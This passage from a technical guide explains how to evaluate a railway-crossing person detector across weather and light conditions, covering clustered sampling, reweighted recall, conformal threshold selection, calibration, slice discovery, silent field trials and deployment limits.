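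Comparing two detectors on the same images takes a different calculation, because most people are either easy for both to find or hard for both. Suppose detector A finds 60 of the 100 people in fog and detector B finds 66. If B found 10 people that A missed, and A found 4 that B missed, only those 14 people distinguish the two. Two equally good detectors would produce a split at least as uneven as 10 to 4 about 18% of the time, so finding six more people is weak evidence that B is better.

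### A hundred people from five mornings

People filmed on the same morning share the same fog, so their results are not independent. If the detector misses one of them, it will probably miss others. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

**design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ**

Here m is the number of people from each morning, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how similar the results are within a morning. ρ is about 0 if mornings differ no more than they would by chance, and 1 if the detector finds everyone or no one on each morning. The number of people divided by the design effect is the number of independent people that would give the same precision.

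Suppose the 100 people come from five foggy mornings, 20 from each, and the detector finds 19, 16, 12, 9 and 4 of them. A standard estimate of ρ from these counts is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 100 people give about as much information as 15 independent ones. The interval for recall widens from 50–70% to about 36–80%. Even this interval is too narrow, because five mornings give only a rough estimate of ρ.

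| Foggy mornings | People from each | Total people | Worth, if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 15 |
| 5 | 40 | 200 | 16 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 45 |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 77 |

Filming twice as many people on the same five mornings raises the effective sample size by only about one. It can never exceed 5/0.3, or about 17, however many people the railway films on those mornings. Spreading the same 100 people over 20 mornings instead of five triples the effective sample size. A railway that plans staged walks should therefore send out a few people on each of many foggy mornings instead of a crowd on one.

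Patel and Jung's results depended heavily on this choice of unit. They tested a lidar detector that discards detections below a confidence threshold, and asked whether a threshold chosen in one condition would keep the share of wrong detections below a limit in another. Between conditions, they changed the distance, the weather, or both the dataset and the detector. They got a definite answer in 168 of 240 tests when they counted every frame as independent, but in only 5 of 240 when they counted each recording as one unit.

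Recordings are a better unit to count than frames, since neighbouring frames in one of the datasets were half a second apart and contained the same cars in nearly the same positions. That dataset had 150 evaluation recordings, 24 of them in daytime rain. Showing that a 1% limit holds takes at least 299 independent units, so these recordings could not have shown it even if the detector had made no errors. Some recordings also came from the same vehicle on the same day, so the number of independent units may be even lower.

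### Fixed quotas, then reweighting

Suppose the railway can label 2,400 people. If it samples them at random from the winter footage, it will get about 840 on clear days but only 72 in thick fog at night and 48 in thin fog at night. Thin fog at night accounts for 2% of winter crossings, so the railway would have to label about 15,000 people to get 300 in that condition.

The alternative is a quota of 300 people for each of the eight conditions, chosen at random within the condition. The quota sample has far more fog than a real winter, so the railway then has to reweight the recalls to the deployment mix. These invented results show how much difference that makes:

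| Condition | Share of people in winter | Found, of 300 | Recall (95% interval) | Share of all winter misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 35% | 291 | 97% (94–98%) | 5% |
| Daytime snow | 12% | 210 | 70% (65–75%) | 17% |
| Thin fog by day | 3% | 180 | 60% (54–65%) | 6% |
| Thick fog by day | 5% | 120 | 40% (35–46%) | 14% |
| Clear night | 33% | 240 | 80% (75–84%) | 31% |
| Snowy night | 7% | 180 | 60% (54–65%) | 13% |
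| Thin fog at night | 2% | 150 | 50% (44–56%) | 5% |
| Thick fog at night | 3% | 75 | 25% (20–30%) | 10% |

The model found 1,446 of 2,400 people, an unweighted recall of 60%. The reweighted recall is 78.5%, which is the figure that applies to the winter.

Quotas make the overall figure slightly less precise. Its margin is ±1.8 points, compared with ±1.6 for a random sample of the same size, because the quotas take labels away from clear days and nights, which have the most weight. In return, the margin for thick fog at night shrinks from ±10 points to ±5. That is a good trade for a safety test. (All these margins treat the 300 people as independent, so they are too narrow if the people come from a few spells of weather.)

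Quotas also let the railway change the mix later. If it installs the detector at a foggier crossing with a similar view, it can weight the same eight recalls by that crossing's shares without labelling anything new.

The chance that at least one limit is wrong grows with the number of conditions tested. If the railway wants 95% confidence that its limits hold in all eight conditions, Patel and Jung advise dividing the 5% error probability by the number of results. Each condition then has a 0.625% error probability, and the model must detect 505 people without a miss, instead of 299, to support a 1% miss rate.

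### The average, the worst condition and the full table

The railway could report the winter average of 78.5%, the 25% for the worst condition, or the whole table. The average is the right figure for estimating how many people the detector will miss over a winter, but it is correct for only one mix of conditions.

The worst-condition score doesn't depend on how often each condition occurs. An average can't be lower than its lowest part, so if recall is at least 25% in every condition, it is at least 25% in any combination of them. This holds only while each condition stays as it was in the test. If next winter's thick fog is denser than the thick fog in the test, recall could fall below 25%.

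The worst score doesn't reflect how common a condition is. Thick fog at night causes only 10% of the misses, while clear nights cause 31%, so a railway that judged its detector by the worst score alone might spend the winter working on the smaller source of misses.

Small samples also make the worst score look worse than it is. Suppose the true recall is 80% in all eight conditions, and the railway tests 20 people in each. The lowest of the eight results will typically be about 67% by chance. With 300 people in each, it will be about 77%.

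The worst score also depends on how the railway divides the conditions. If it combined thin and thick fog at night into one row, that row's recall would be 35% in the winter mix, and the worst score would rise by ten points with no change to the detector.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) show in *CUBICS*, using real images, how far results for individual conditions can differ from the average. They trained a detector on BDD100K and counted the people it found in each combination of weather and time of day.

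| Condition | People found | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 of 24,650 | 65% |
| Clear day | 2,758 of 4,242 | 65% |
| Rainy night | 218 of 375 | 58% |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 5 of 22 | 23% |

The average is the same as the clear-day score, so it gives no sign of trouble in fog. But the count, 5 of 22, is the same as for the night trucks, so the interval is also about 8% to 45%. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because BDD100K's validation set has only 13 foggy images and some of the 22 people must appear in the same image.

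*CUBICS* reports an estimate with a separate measure of uncertainty. Its starting assumption is equivalent to adding two imaginary examples, one found and one missed, so 5 of 22 people found becomes 6 of 24, or 25%. The test set had only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. The plain recall is 0%, while *CUBICS* gives 33% and marks it as highly uncertain. The 33% comes mostly from the starting assumption, so the uncertainty is the useful part of that result. For a condition with few examples, publishing the raw counts would be just as informative and easier to check.

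Wrong weather tags can badly distort the score for a condition with few examples. Herd and colleagues imitated tagging errors by moving some clear-day results into the foggy set, and even small amounts visibly raised the fog score. By a rough calculation, tagging 1% of the clear-day people as foggy would add 42 people to the foggy set, of whom the detector found about 27. Fog recall would rise from 5 of 22 (23%) to 32 of 64 (50%). An evaluator should therefore check every image in a small condition by hand.

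The best thing to publish is the full table, with the number of people and the number of separate spells of weather in each row. An owner who needs a single figure can calculate the average or minimum from the table, but can't reconstruct the table from either figure.

### Why mAP doesn't help to choose a threshold

All the recalls above apply at one detection threshold, whereas mAP covers all thresholds. To calculate average precision for one class, an evaluator sorts the detections by confidence and moves the threshold down the list, recording recall and precision (the share of detections that are right) at each step. Average precision is the area under the resulting precision-recall curve, and mAP is the mean of average precision over all classes.

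Confidence scores affect mAP only through their order. If fog halved every score and changed nothing else, mAP would stay the same, but a system with a threshold of 0.5 would no longer report anyone.

Patel and Jung measured a milder effect of this kind in rain. With a threshold chosen in clear weather to keep wrong detections below 10% of those accepted, the wrong share was 9% in clear weather and 17% in rain. AUROC, another score that covers all thresholds, did not reflect this increase. It is 1 when a detector's uncertainty separates right from wrong detections perfectly and 0.5 when it does no better than chance, and it was 0.84 in clear weather and 0.86 in rain.

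One reason is that a larger share of the detector's output was wrong in rain, 42% compared with 33% in clear weather, and AUROC doesn't depend on that share. The rain results come from only 24 recordings, which differed from the clear ones in place and traffic, so they don't prove that rain was the cause.

### A clear-day threshold used at night

For *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (November 2026) measured misses by a detector trained on everyday photographs, varying only its threshold. They required it to miss, on average, at most 20% of the vehicles, two-wheelers and people in each image.

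On BDD100K, a threshold that met the 20% miss limit on clear days gave miss rates of 28% to 36% at night, depending on the weather. Choosing a separate threshold for each night condition brought misses back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, enough for a crossing camera to stop every train.

Meeting the limit produced so many false alarms partly because 11% to 18% of the objects got no usable box at any threshold. If 18% are always missed, a 20% limit on misses allows only another 2%, so the threshold has to fall almost to zero. A 10% limit would be impossible to meet. Some of the false alarms may also be real objects that labellers couldn't see in the dark. A detector trained on night driving would probably produce fewer false alarms at the same limit.

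The number of false alarms can be much lower in daytime. DAWN is a collection of about 1,000 real traffic photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and blowing sand. With a single threshold for all four conditions, the detector missed 25% of objects in fog. With a separate threshold for each condition, it missed about 19% in every condition and produced 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

A detector can always meet a limit on one kind of error by making more of the other. Taylor and colleagues limited misses and got up to 117 false alarms per image. Patel and Jung limited wrong detections to 1% of those accepted. The thresholds carried over from another condition that met this limit each discarded at least 71% of the correct detections. Patel and Jung recommend also limiting missed objects. The railway likewise needs a minimum recall and a maximum number of false alarms per day for each condition,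 and should report its results on both at the threshold it will use.

Separate thresholds also require the system to know the current condition. Taylor and colleagues tried to estimate the weather from the camera alone, but couldn't reliably identify fog. A visibility sensor at the crossing would help, although its errors would affect recall. Otherwise the railway can use one threshold low enough for every condition and accept the extra false alarms on clear days.

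### Choosing a threshold by conformal risk control

Taylor and colleagues chose their thresholds with conformal risk control, a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, developed to keep an average error below a chosen limit. It uses calibration images, which are labelled images kept for choosing the threshold and separate from both the training and the test images. The rule is to take the highest threshold τ for which:

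**n/(n + 1) × R(τ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α**

Here n is the number of calibration images, R(τ) is the average share of people missed per image at threshold τ, and α is the limit. For the railway, with 99 foggy images that each contain at least one person and a limit of 20%, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Insert the numbers: 0.99 × R(τ) + 0.01 ≤ 0.20.
2. Solve for R(τ), which may be at most 0.19/0.99, or about 19.2%.
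3. Run the detector on the 99 images and calculate the average share missed at each threshold.
4. Choose the highest threshold at which that average is no more than 19.2%.

The margin of 0.8 points allows for the next, unlabelled image. The rule counts everyone in that image as missed and still requires the average share of misses over all 100 images to be at most 20%. If the new image is equally likely to be any of the 100, its expected share of misses can't exceed that average. The margin shrinks as n grows. The calibration average may be at most 11.1% with 9 images and 19.9% with 999.

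The proof requires that lowering the threshold never increases the loss. This holds for misses, since a lower threshold only adds boxes, but not always for the share of detections that are wrong, because a higher threshold can remove a correct detection and keep a wrong one. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes a remedy from the original method, which replaces each image's loss with its highest value at that setting or any more cautious one. The limit then holds, but the resulting threshold may be much more cautious than necessary.

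The 20% is an average over many possible sets of calibration images, so a threshold chosen from one set can do worse. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on outlining gut polyps, with 1,000 calibration images and a limit of 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share missed averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so many splits exceeded 10%. Patel and Jung used a stricter method that keeps the error within the limit with 95% probability but needs more data.

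#### Test and calibration images must be exchangeable

Conformal risk control assumes that the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely. Clear-day calibration images and a night image are not exchangeable, which is why the clear-day threshold failed at night.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a limit that holds when the assumption fails. It equals α plus the sum of the total variation distances between each calibration image's distribution and the new image's. With 99 calibration images and a distance of only 0.01 for each, the limit rises from 20% to 119%, which is uninformative because a miss rate can't exceed 100%. The miss rate wouldn't necessarily rise to 100%, but the proof no longer excludes it.

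If only the mix of conditions has changed, and the evaluator knows by how much, they can restore the limit by weighting the calibration images to match the new mix. As with reweighted recall, this doesn't work for a condition missing from the calibration images.

Separating the images by condition removes the largest differences between them, but images still differ from one spell of weather to the next. An image from next month's fog is not exchangeable with 99 images from five mornings in November. The railway could treat each morning as one unit and use its average share of misses. With five mornings (n = 5), the rule allows a calibration average of only 4%, and the limit then applies to the average morning. With fewer than four mornings, no threshold can satisfy a 20% limit.

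#### What is finished and what is planned

Taylor and colleagues have run the tests of separate thresholds described above. They also propose a different rule, in which the owner states how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one miss. Call that number λ, and let p be the probability that a box contains a real object. Keeping the box costs 1 − p false alarms on average, and dropping it costs λp. The cheaper choice is to keep the box whenever:

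**p ≥ 1/(1 + λ)**

A railway that would accept 99 false alarms to avoid one miss would keep every box with at least a 1% probability of being correct. Taylor and colleagues have fitted a model that estimates this probability and have run some of its tests. When they compared thresholds by a weighted total of false alarms and misses, setting a separate threshold for each weather condition was no better than using a single threshold.

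The new rule does not yet limit the miss rate. Taylor and colleagues plan to add a limit by applying conformal risk control to λ, and to compare the result with separate thresholds. They also plan to adjust the probabilities for each condition and to run tests with less training data, a smaller detector and lower image resolution.

### What calibration error leaves out

The rule based on λ works only if the probabilities are accurate. Expected calibration error is the usual check. The evaluator sorts the detector's boxes into groups by confidence, such as 0.7 to 0.8, and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its boxes that are right:

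**calibration error = sum over groups of (share of boxes in the group × |share right − average confidence|)**

Suppose a detector produces 100 boxes with an average confidence of 0.8, of which 70 are right, and 300 boxes with an average confidence of 0.3, of which 90 are right. Average confidence is 0.1 too high in the first group and matches the accuracy in the second. The first group contains a quarter of the boxes, so the calibration error is 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025.

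Calibration error leaves out people who get no box, as YOLO11m's results at night showed. If 100 people walk past and a detector produces 20 boxes with a confidence of 0.9, of which 18 are right, its calibration error is zero but its recall is only 18%. Calibration error can still reveal some problems in the dark. In the same night test, it rose from 0.20 to 0.26 for Faster R-CNN and from 0.44 to 0.58 for DETR.

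Calibration error can also be low overall but large in a particular condition or close to the threshold. Taylor and colleagues' probabilities had a calibration error of only 0.11 percentage points on BDD100K, but on DAWN's fog images, about 17% of the boxes given a probability near 9% contained real objects. With λ at 10, the threshold is 9.1%, so the system would discard some boxes just below it that were worth keeping. The railway should check calibration separately in each condition, using boxes close to its threshold, and report recall alongside it.

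## Finding failure conditions that nobody listed

Scoring each condition separately reveals failures only in conditions that someone thought to list. Wiesbrock considers it impossible to list every conceivable driving situation, and unexpected situations arise at railway crossings too. Suppose low sun reflects off the wet rails on some winter mornings, and the detector misses half of the people who cross in front of the glare. If the people crossing in the glare make up 1% of all the people on clear days, these misses account for only half a percentage point of the 3% clear-day miss rate, and nobody will notice them in the total.

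If the labelled test images include some of this glare, software can search the detector's errors for it. Otherwise, the railway has to record more footage at the crossing and decide which images to label.

### Grouping errors by what the images have in common

Slice discovery is an automatic search for groups of similar images on which a model does badly. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, described an early method that newer ones still use as a comparison. Domino works on classifiers, but the railway could adapt it by cutting out the area around each labelled person and recording whether the detector found them. It would then take three steps:

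1. Use CLIP, the model trained on captioned pictures, to turn each cut-out into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar pictures get similar embeddings, and a phrase gets an embedding close to those of the pictures it describes.
2. Sort the cut-outs into groups with similar embeddings and similar results.
3. Average the embeddings in each group, subtract the average for all people, and pick the phrase that best matches the difference. For people in snow, the subtraction removes what all pictures of people share and should leave something close to "snow".

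The second step looks for the groups that maximise this total:

**sum over images of log [sum over groups of P(group) × P(embedding | group) × P(label | group)^γ × P(prediction | group)^γ]**

Here the label is the correct answer, the prediction is the model's answer, and γ sets how much errors count compared with appearance. Every cut-out at the crossing has the label "person", so of these two, only the prediction helps sort the cut-outs into groups. Suppose a cut-out's appearance fits two equally large groups equally well, and the detector missed 80% of the people in the first group and 5% in the second. If it missed this person too, the cut-out is 80/5 = 16 times as likely to belong to the first group as to the second when γ is 1, and equally likely to belong to either when γ is 0. A very high γ produces groups full of errors that may have little else in common.

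The algorithm starts with provisional groups and calculates how likely each image is to belong to each group. It then updates the groups' averages and error rates, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings, each with a planted gap, meaning a group on which they had arranged for a model to do badly. Some groups were rare, making up 1% to 10% of a class, as night photographs might. Domino found 36% of the gaps, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For rare groups of photographs, its first choice of phrase to describe the group was correct about 35% of the time. The tests used photographs, X-rays and brain recordings, and did not focus on weather.

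### Using language models to suggest what might go wrong

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, designed a newer method for object detectors:

1. A language model reads a description of the task and lists conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle at night".
2. A vision-language model describes parts of a sample of the images, and the language model turns recurring features into more hypotheses.
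3. The vision-language model judges how well each hypothesis fits each object or false alarm. The probability it gives to "yes" rather than "no" becomes a score from 0 to 1.
4. The method keeps a hypothesis if errors become more common as the score rises.

In a test of GH-ESD, experts identified 21 kinds of detection error in about 12,000 real images. On average, 73% of GH-ESD's ten best matches for each kind were right. *HiBug2* (2025), which tags objects with attributes and searches for combinations with many errors, reached 63%. On NICO++, a collection of photographs with deliberate links between objects and their surroundings, GH-ESD scored 64% to 69%, while Domino scored 24% to 27%.

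The detection test was easier than a real search, because Zhang and colleagues replaced all errors outside the 21 kinds with correct answers. Most of the success came from the language model's general knowledge. Its own hypotheses scored 62% alone, compared with 21% for those drawn from the images. GH-ESD therefore works largely by using general knowledge to extend the list of conditions. It should be good at suggesting conditions such as people hidden behind umbrellas, but less good at finding a problem peculiar to one crossing.

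*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) groups errors by the intermediate concepts that a model got wrong, such as "dark skin" in a skin cancer classifier. This links the explanation directly to the model's calculations, but it requires a model built to predict such concepts first, which ordinary detectors don't do. *CB-SLICE* also ranks the groups for review and moves very small ones down, which saves time but could put a rare kind of weather at the bottom of the list.

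### Why a suspected gap needs fresh images

If the railway tests the detector on 200 groups at the 5% level, it should expect about 10 false alarms even if the detector has no real weakness in any of them. Suppose the detector is weak on 10 of the groups and the test flags 8 of those. The other 190 should produce 9 or 10 false alarms, so more than half of the flagged groups would be false alarms. The number of groups can also be much larger than 200. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, HiBug2 produced 3,666 groups, and 36% of them were related to a known kind of error. GH-ESD produced 102 groups, and 74% of them were related to a known kind of error.

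The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false discoveries. For each group, the evaluator calculates a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance, and then sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 200 groups and an acceptable share of 10%, the threshold for the k-th p-value is k/200 × 0.10, which gives 0.0005 for the first, 0.001 for the second, and so on. The evaluator finds the largest k whose p-value is at or below its threshold and keeps the first k groups.

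This correction is not enough if the software used the errors to form the groups. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, give the example of a model that is right on 90% of images of zebras with people. A method that returns only the other 10% makes it look as if the model always fails on such images. The railway therefore needs to test each suspicion on new images:

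1. Describe the suspected gap in words, such as "person in front of glare from wet rails".
2. Collect new images that match the description, without looking at the detector's results.
3. Compare recall on them with recall on similar images without the glare, with people at the same distances.
4. If there are several suspected gaps, divide the 5% error probability by their number.

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar check. Fifteen computer science students looked at groups of photographs and described where they thought the model did badly. The researchers then measured the model's accuracy on up to 40 photographs that matched each description, and counted the description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 points below average. About half of the descriptions failed this check.

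| Source of the group | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot, another slice discovery method | 49% |
| Random selection of errors | 35% |
| All 136 descriptions with enough photographs | 51% |

The photographs came from the same collection as the original groups and may have overlapped with them, so the success rate on new images could be lower. The students' descriptions were no more likely to be correct when they matched at least 15 of the 20 pictures in a group (60%, compared with 61% for all Domino and PlaneSpot groups). Three students looked at each group, and all three gave the same explanation for only a quarter of the groups. The railway should ask several people to describe each group and test all of their explanations.

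### Hiding a known condition from the search

To find out how well its search works, the railway can hide a condition it already knows about:

1. Choose a condition with low recall, such as daytime snow at 70%, and relabel its images as clear days.
2. Run the search on the combined images.
3. Count it as a success if most of the ten best matches in some group show snow, and someone who doesn't know what was hidden describes the group as snow.
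4. Repeat this with other conditions, and with fewer of the hidden images, so that they make up 10%, 3% and then 1% of the set.
5. Shuffle the results at random, so that "missed" no longer depends on the image, and run the search again. Any gap it now reports is false.

Plumb and colleagues ran a similar check by deliberately mislabelling some training images, so that models learned to fail on chosen groups. They first used drawings of simple shapes and then real photographs:

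| Method | Planted gaps found in drawings | Planted gaps found in photographs |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |

The methods did much worse on photographs, even though Plumb and colleagues used a looser definition of success there. The methods also found fewer gaps when a model had several, partly because they merged separate gaps into one group. The railway's detector probably has several weaknesses at once, so the railway should also try hiding two or three conditions together.

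A search that uses a language model needs a harder test than finding snow or fog, because the model's output would include those even without any images. Testing whether it finds withheld conditions such as glare from wet rails, or track workers in reflective strips, would be more informative. The railway also has few conditions to withhold. If the search finds 5 of 8 withheld conditions, the exact 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 24% to 91%. Finding no new gaps is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

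### Running the detector silently at the crossing

Slice discovery can't find a condition that is missing from the images. In a silent trial, the camera and detector run at the crossing, but their output doesn't affect the trains and the railway keeps its existing precautions. Nobody can label a whole winter of video, so the railway needs signals that point to the images worth checking:

- **Distance from the test set.** Software computes an embedding for each new image and measures how far it is from the nearest test image. The railway could flag any image that is farther away than 99% of test images are from their own nearest neighbours.
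- **Disagreement.** Radar reports something the size of a person where the detector draws no box, or a second detector with different training data finds someone the first one missed.
- **Vanishing people.** The detector finds someone, loses them for half a second and finds them again in almost the same place. Unless they walked behind a post, it probably missed them in between.

All three signals have blind spots. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues found in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) that common measures of distance between datasets did not reliably predict changes in accuracy on natural shifts. Distance can help the railway choose images to label, but it doesn't show how badly the detector does on them. Two detectors may agree because both miss the same person in fog, and a check for people who vanish from the detections can't flag someone the detector never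 found. The railway should therefore also label a random sample from every day of the trial.

The overlap between two signals can be used to estimate roughly how many of the model's misses neither signal revealed. Suppose radar reveals 40 missed people and the vanishing check reveals 30, with 12 on both lists. Radar therefore revealed 12 of the vanishing check's 30, or 40%. If the signals are independent, radar also revealed about 40% of all misses, so the total is about 100. The two lists contain 58 different people, so about 42 are on neither. This is probably an underestimate, because someone far away in thick fog is hard to detect with either signal.

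A trial can also be too short. If an unlisted condition occurs on 1% of days and the days are independent, a 120-day trial has a 70% chance of including it. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 days, or more if the condition comes in spells.

### Holding out the latest winter or a new crossing

Developers can also reserve the most recent winter for a single test. They train the detector, set its threshold and write the list of conditions using only earlier images. They then compare the detector's recall in the reserved winter with the recall they would expect from its scores for each condition and that winter's weather.

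Suppose the prediction is 78.5%, but the detector finds 426 of 600 people, or 71%. The margin is about ±3.6 points if the detections are independent, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The list may be missing a condition, or a listed condition such as fog may have been more severe than in the test. The railway can search the misses for the cause, but it then needs another winter to collect unexamined data for the next test.

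To estimate performance at new sites, the developers can train on all crossings except one, test on that one, and repeat for each crossing. They should publish the result for each crossing, because a new crossing may be more like the worst one than the average one.

Yoo, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability*, left out each of ten vehicle datasets in turn to test a method that estimates a detector's mAP without labels. For one detector, the estimate's error ranged from 0.4 percentage points on one dataset to 13.8 on another.

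### Estimating accuracy without labels

If such estimates were reliable, the railway could find bad conditions in its field footage without labelling any of it. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a simple method for classifiers, average thresholded confidence:

1. Measure accuracy on labelled images. Suppose it is 90%.
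2. Find the confidence that 90% of those images exceed, say 0.7.
3. Run the classifier on the unlabelled images. If 75% of them exceed 0.7, the estimated accuracy is 75%.

The estimate is right only if confidence and accuracy fall together. Garg and colleagues show that no estimation method can work in general without assumptions about the classifier or the shift. For example, suppose a classifier answers "nobody there" for 100 images of thick fog. If the track was empty each time, the classifier's accuracy is 100%. If fog completely hid a person in 30 of the images, its accuracy is 70%. The images and the classifier's confidence could be identical in both cases, so any method that uses only those must give the same estimate.

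Average confidence is an even simpler estimate of accuracy, but Guillory and colleagues found it too optimistic. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports the same for radar. Guillory and colleagues got more useful estimates by subtracting the fall in confidence from the known accuracy. For example, if accuracy was 95% and average confidence falls from 97% to 87%, the new estimate is 85%.

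Averaging confidence is also difficult with object detectors because a missed vehicle has no box and therefore no confidence score, as Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*.

Yoo, Kwon and colleagues estimate a detector's mAP from the many overlapping boxes it produces before it discards all but the best. Several confident boxes in one place suggest a real object, while several weak ones suggest a mistake. The researchers used artificially damaged images to learn how these patterns relate to mAP. For pedestrians, the estimates were off by about 3.6 points on average, compared with 6.6 for an older method, average thresholded confidence. For one vehicle detector with a true mAP of about 40%, the older method was off by 53 points in one test and 62 in another.

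Results in low light were encouraging. On ExDark, a collection of dark photographs, the new method's estimates for cars were off by 1.9 to 3.6 points after the researchers fitted it on images with artificial noise, blur and weather. But on the tenth of images where the detectors did worst, the average error was about 13 points. Fitting the method only on very low scores reduced the error to less than 6 points, but to do that, the railway would already have to know that its detector was failing.

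There is less evidence from real bad weather. *Semantic Prism* (2026) took models trained on ordinary street scenes and tested them on 406 ACDC images of fog, night, rain and snow. Four models that assign every pixel to a class had calibration errors between 8.5% and 12.1%. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the calibration error, so it would have been off by at most about 12 points. That limit applies to all four conditions combined, so the error in fog alone could be larger.

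Becker and colleagues trained a small network to estimate a person detector's recall and false alarms at every threshold from a single unlabelled image. The network uses the detector's internal features and was trained on 17 kinds of artificial image damage. Its average error in the precision-recall curve was 0.054, compared with 0.128 when assuming the detector's average behaviour for every image. Combining 32 images from the same condition reduced the error to 0.044, almost as low as using all the available images, so collecting more footage would not remove the remaining error. The tests included no real fog or darkness, so the error could be larger in those conditions.

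Li and colleagues instead searched combinations of simulated fog, low light and rain on real street images. Each condition had nine levels, giving 729 combinations. Their software tested a few, estimated the rest, and chose each new test to settle as many doubtful cases as possible. It needed about 69 tests on average to map the combinations in which a detector met a required score. Such a map can reveal failures that clear-day scores don't suggest. Of three detectors, the one that performed best in clear weather was the only one that fell short in full simulated darkness and fog with a visibility of about 100 metres.

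They also predicted the map for a new view on a known route from one clear image, without testing the detector there. The predictions were right for 78% of the weather combinations, and for 82% after four tests. Always predicting each detector's more common result would have been right about 71% of the time across the study's wider set of conditions, so the gain appears modest. Each detector also needs its own map. Using another detector's map raised the share of wrong predictions from about 1% to 34.5%, so the railway would have to repeat the tests whenever it changed detectors.

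## Deciding where the model may run and watching it in use

Once the railway knows the detector's recall in each condition, it has to decide in which conditions the detector can protect the crossing alone and what to do in the others. In the original winter mix of four conditions, the detector misses 16.85 of every 100 people who cross: 9.0 at night, 3.6 in daytime snow, 3.2 in daytime fog and 1.05 on clear days. If attendants miss no one, posting them at the crossing in daytime snow and fog would reduce the total to 10.05, while posting them at night instead would reduce it to 7.85.

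The number of misses an attendant prevents in an hour is the number of people crossing multiplied by the miss rate, which is 40% in fog and 20% at night. If ten people an hour cross on a foggy morning and four an hour at night, an attendant prevents 4 misses an hour in the fog and 0.8 at night, so a railway that can pay for only a few hours should use them on foggy mornings.

The result also depends on how finely the railway has divided the conditions. The later table of eight conditions, which includes snowy and foggy nights, gives 21.5 misses per 100 people. Staffing the crossing whenever there is snow or fog would reduce that to 7.65, because attendants would also cover the worst nights.

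### Average limits and limits for each condition

A limit on the average miss rate restricts the total harm but not how unevenly the risk is spread. If the railway accepts at most 10 misses per 100 people over the winter, posting attendants at night meets the limit, and posting them in snow and fog narrowly fails it. But with attendants only at night, the detector would still miss 40% of the people who cross in daytime fog. Someone who crosses every morning in the foggy season would face a much higher risk than someone who crosses at noon.

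Setting a limit on the miss rate for each condition prevents this. If the limit is 10% of people, the detector may work alone only on clear days. It also guards against many misses during a long spell of fog.

Limits for each condition, like the worst-condition score, ignore how many people each condition affects, so it makes sense to set a limit on the average as well. The limits for each condition can determine where the detector works alone, and the average can guide which improvement to fund next.

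The railway should compare its limits with the pessimistic end of each interval. If the measured miss rate is 40% on 100 people from five foggy mornings, the true rate could be from about 20% to 64%. A condition with no test images should count as a failure until someone has tested it.

A miss in fog can also be more dangerous than one at night, because the person and the train driver may not see each other until it is too late for either to react. If a miss in fog is three times as likely to end in an accident, fog's 3.2 misses count as 9.6 and outweigh the 9.0 at night. Nobody can measure that factor precisely, but the railway should try a few values and check whether its decision changes.

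The decision also depends on what the detector replaces. If the crossing had no warning system before, a detector that finds 60% of people in fog is better than nothing. If it replaces an attendant, the same detector is much worse than what was there before. "Not allowed to run in fog" should therefore usually mean that nobody may rely on the detector in fog, though it can stay on as an extra.

### Comparing the remedies

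The table shows what several remedies would achieve at the crossing, under invented but plausible assumptions.

| Remedy | Assumption | Misses left per 100 people | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 16.85 | |
| Attendants in snow and fog | They miss no one | 10.05 | Wages, and staff on call when fog forms |
| Retraining on foggy images | Recall in fog rises from 60% to 85% | 14.85 | Labelled images, and repeating every test |
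| Lamps at the crossing | Recall at night rises from 80% to 90% | 12.35 | Equipment; little help in fog |
| Radar | Finds half of the people the camera misses at night, in snow and in fog | 8.95 | Equipment, and more false alarms |

**Restricting use** needs no new technology and works immediately. However, people lose the system's service, and the loss is greatest when they most want it. At a crossing, the restriction could mean attendants, slower trains or a locked gate.

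Retraining needs no extra equipment, but it can lower recall in conditions other than fog. Better recall in fog would prevent 2 misses per 100 people overall. Losing 2.2 percentage points of recall in the other three conditions, where 92% of people cross, would cancel that gain. Such a loss is realistic, since training on artificial fog lowered the recall of Chaar and Weidl's detectors in clear air by 1.7 to 13.9 points. Training on a mixture of clear and foggy images would probably reduce the loss.

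**A second sensor** has to suit the weather and light. Radar helps in fog and darkness, a thermal camera mainly in darkness, and lidar in darkness but much less in fog or snow. Suppose the camera misses 40% of people in fog, radar misses 30%, and the system warns the train if either finds someone. Both sensors miss 12% of people if their failures are independent, but this could rise to 30% if they tend to miss the same people, such as small children far away. The sensors' false alarms also add up, except when both react to the same thing.

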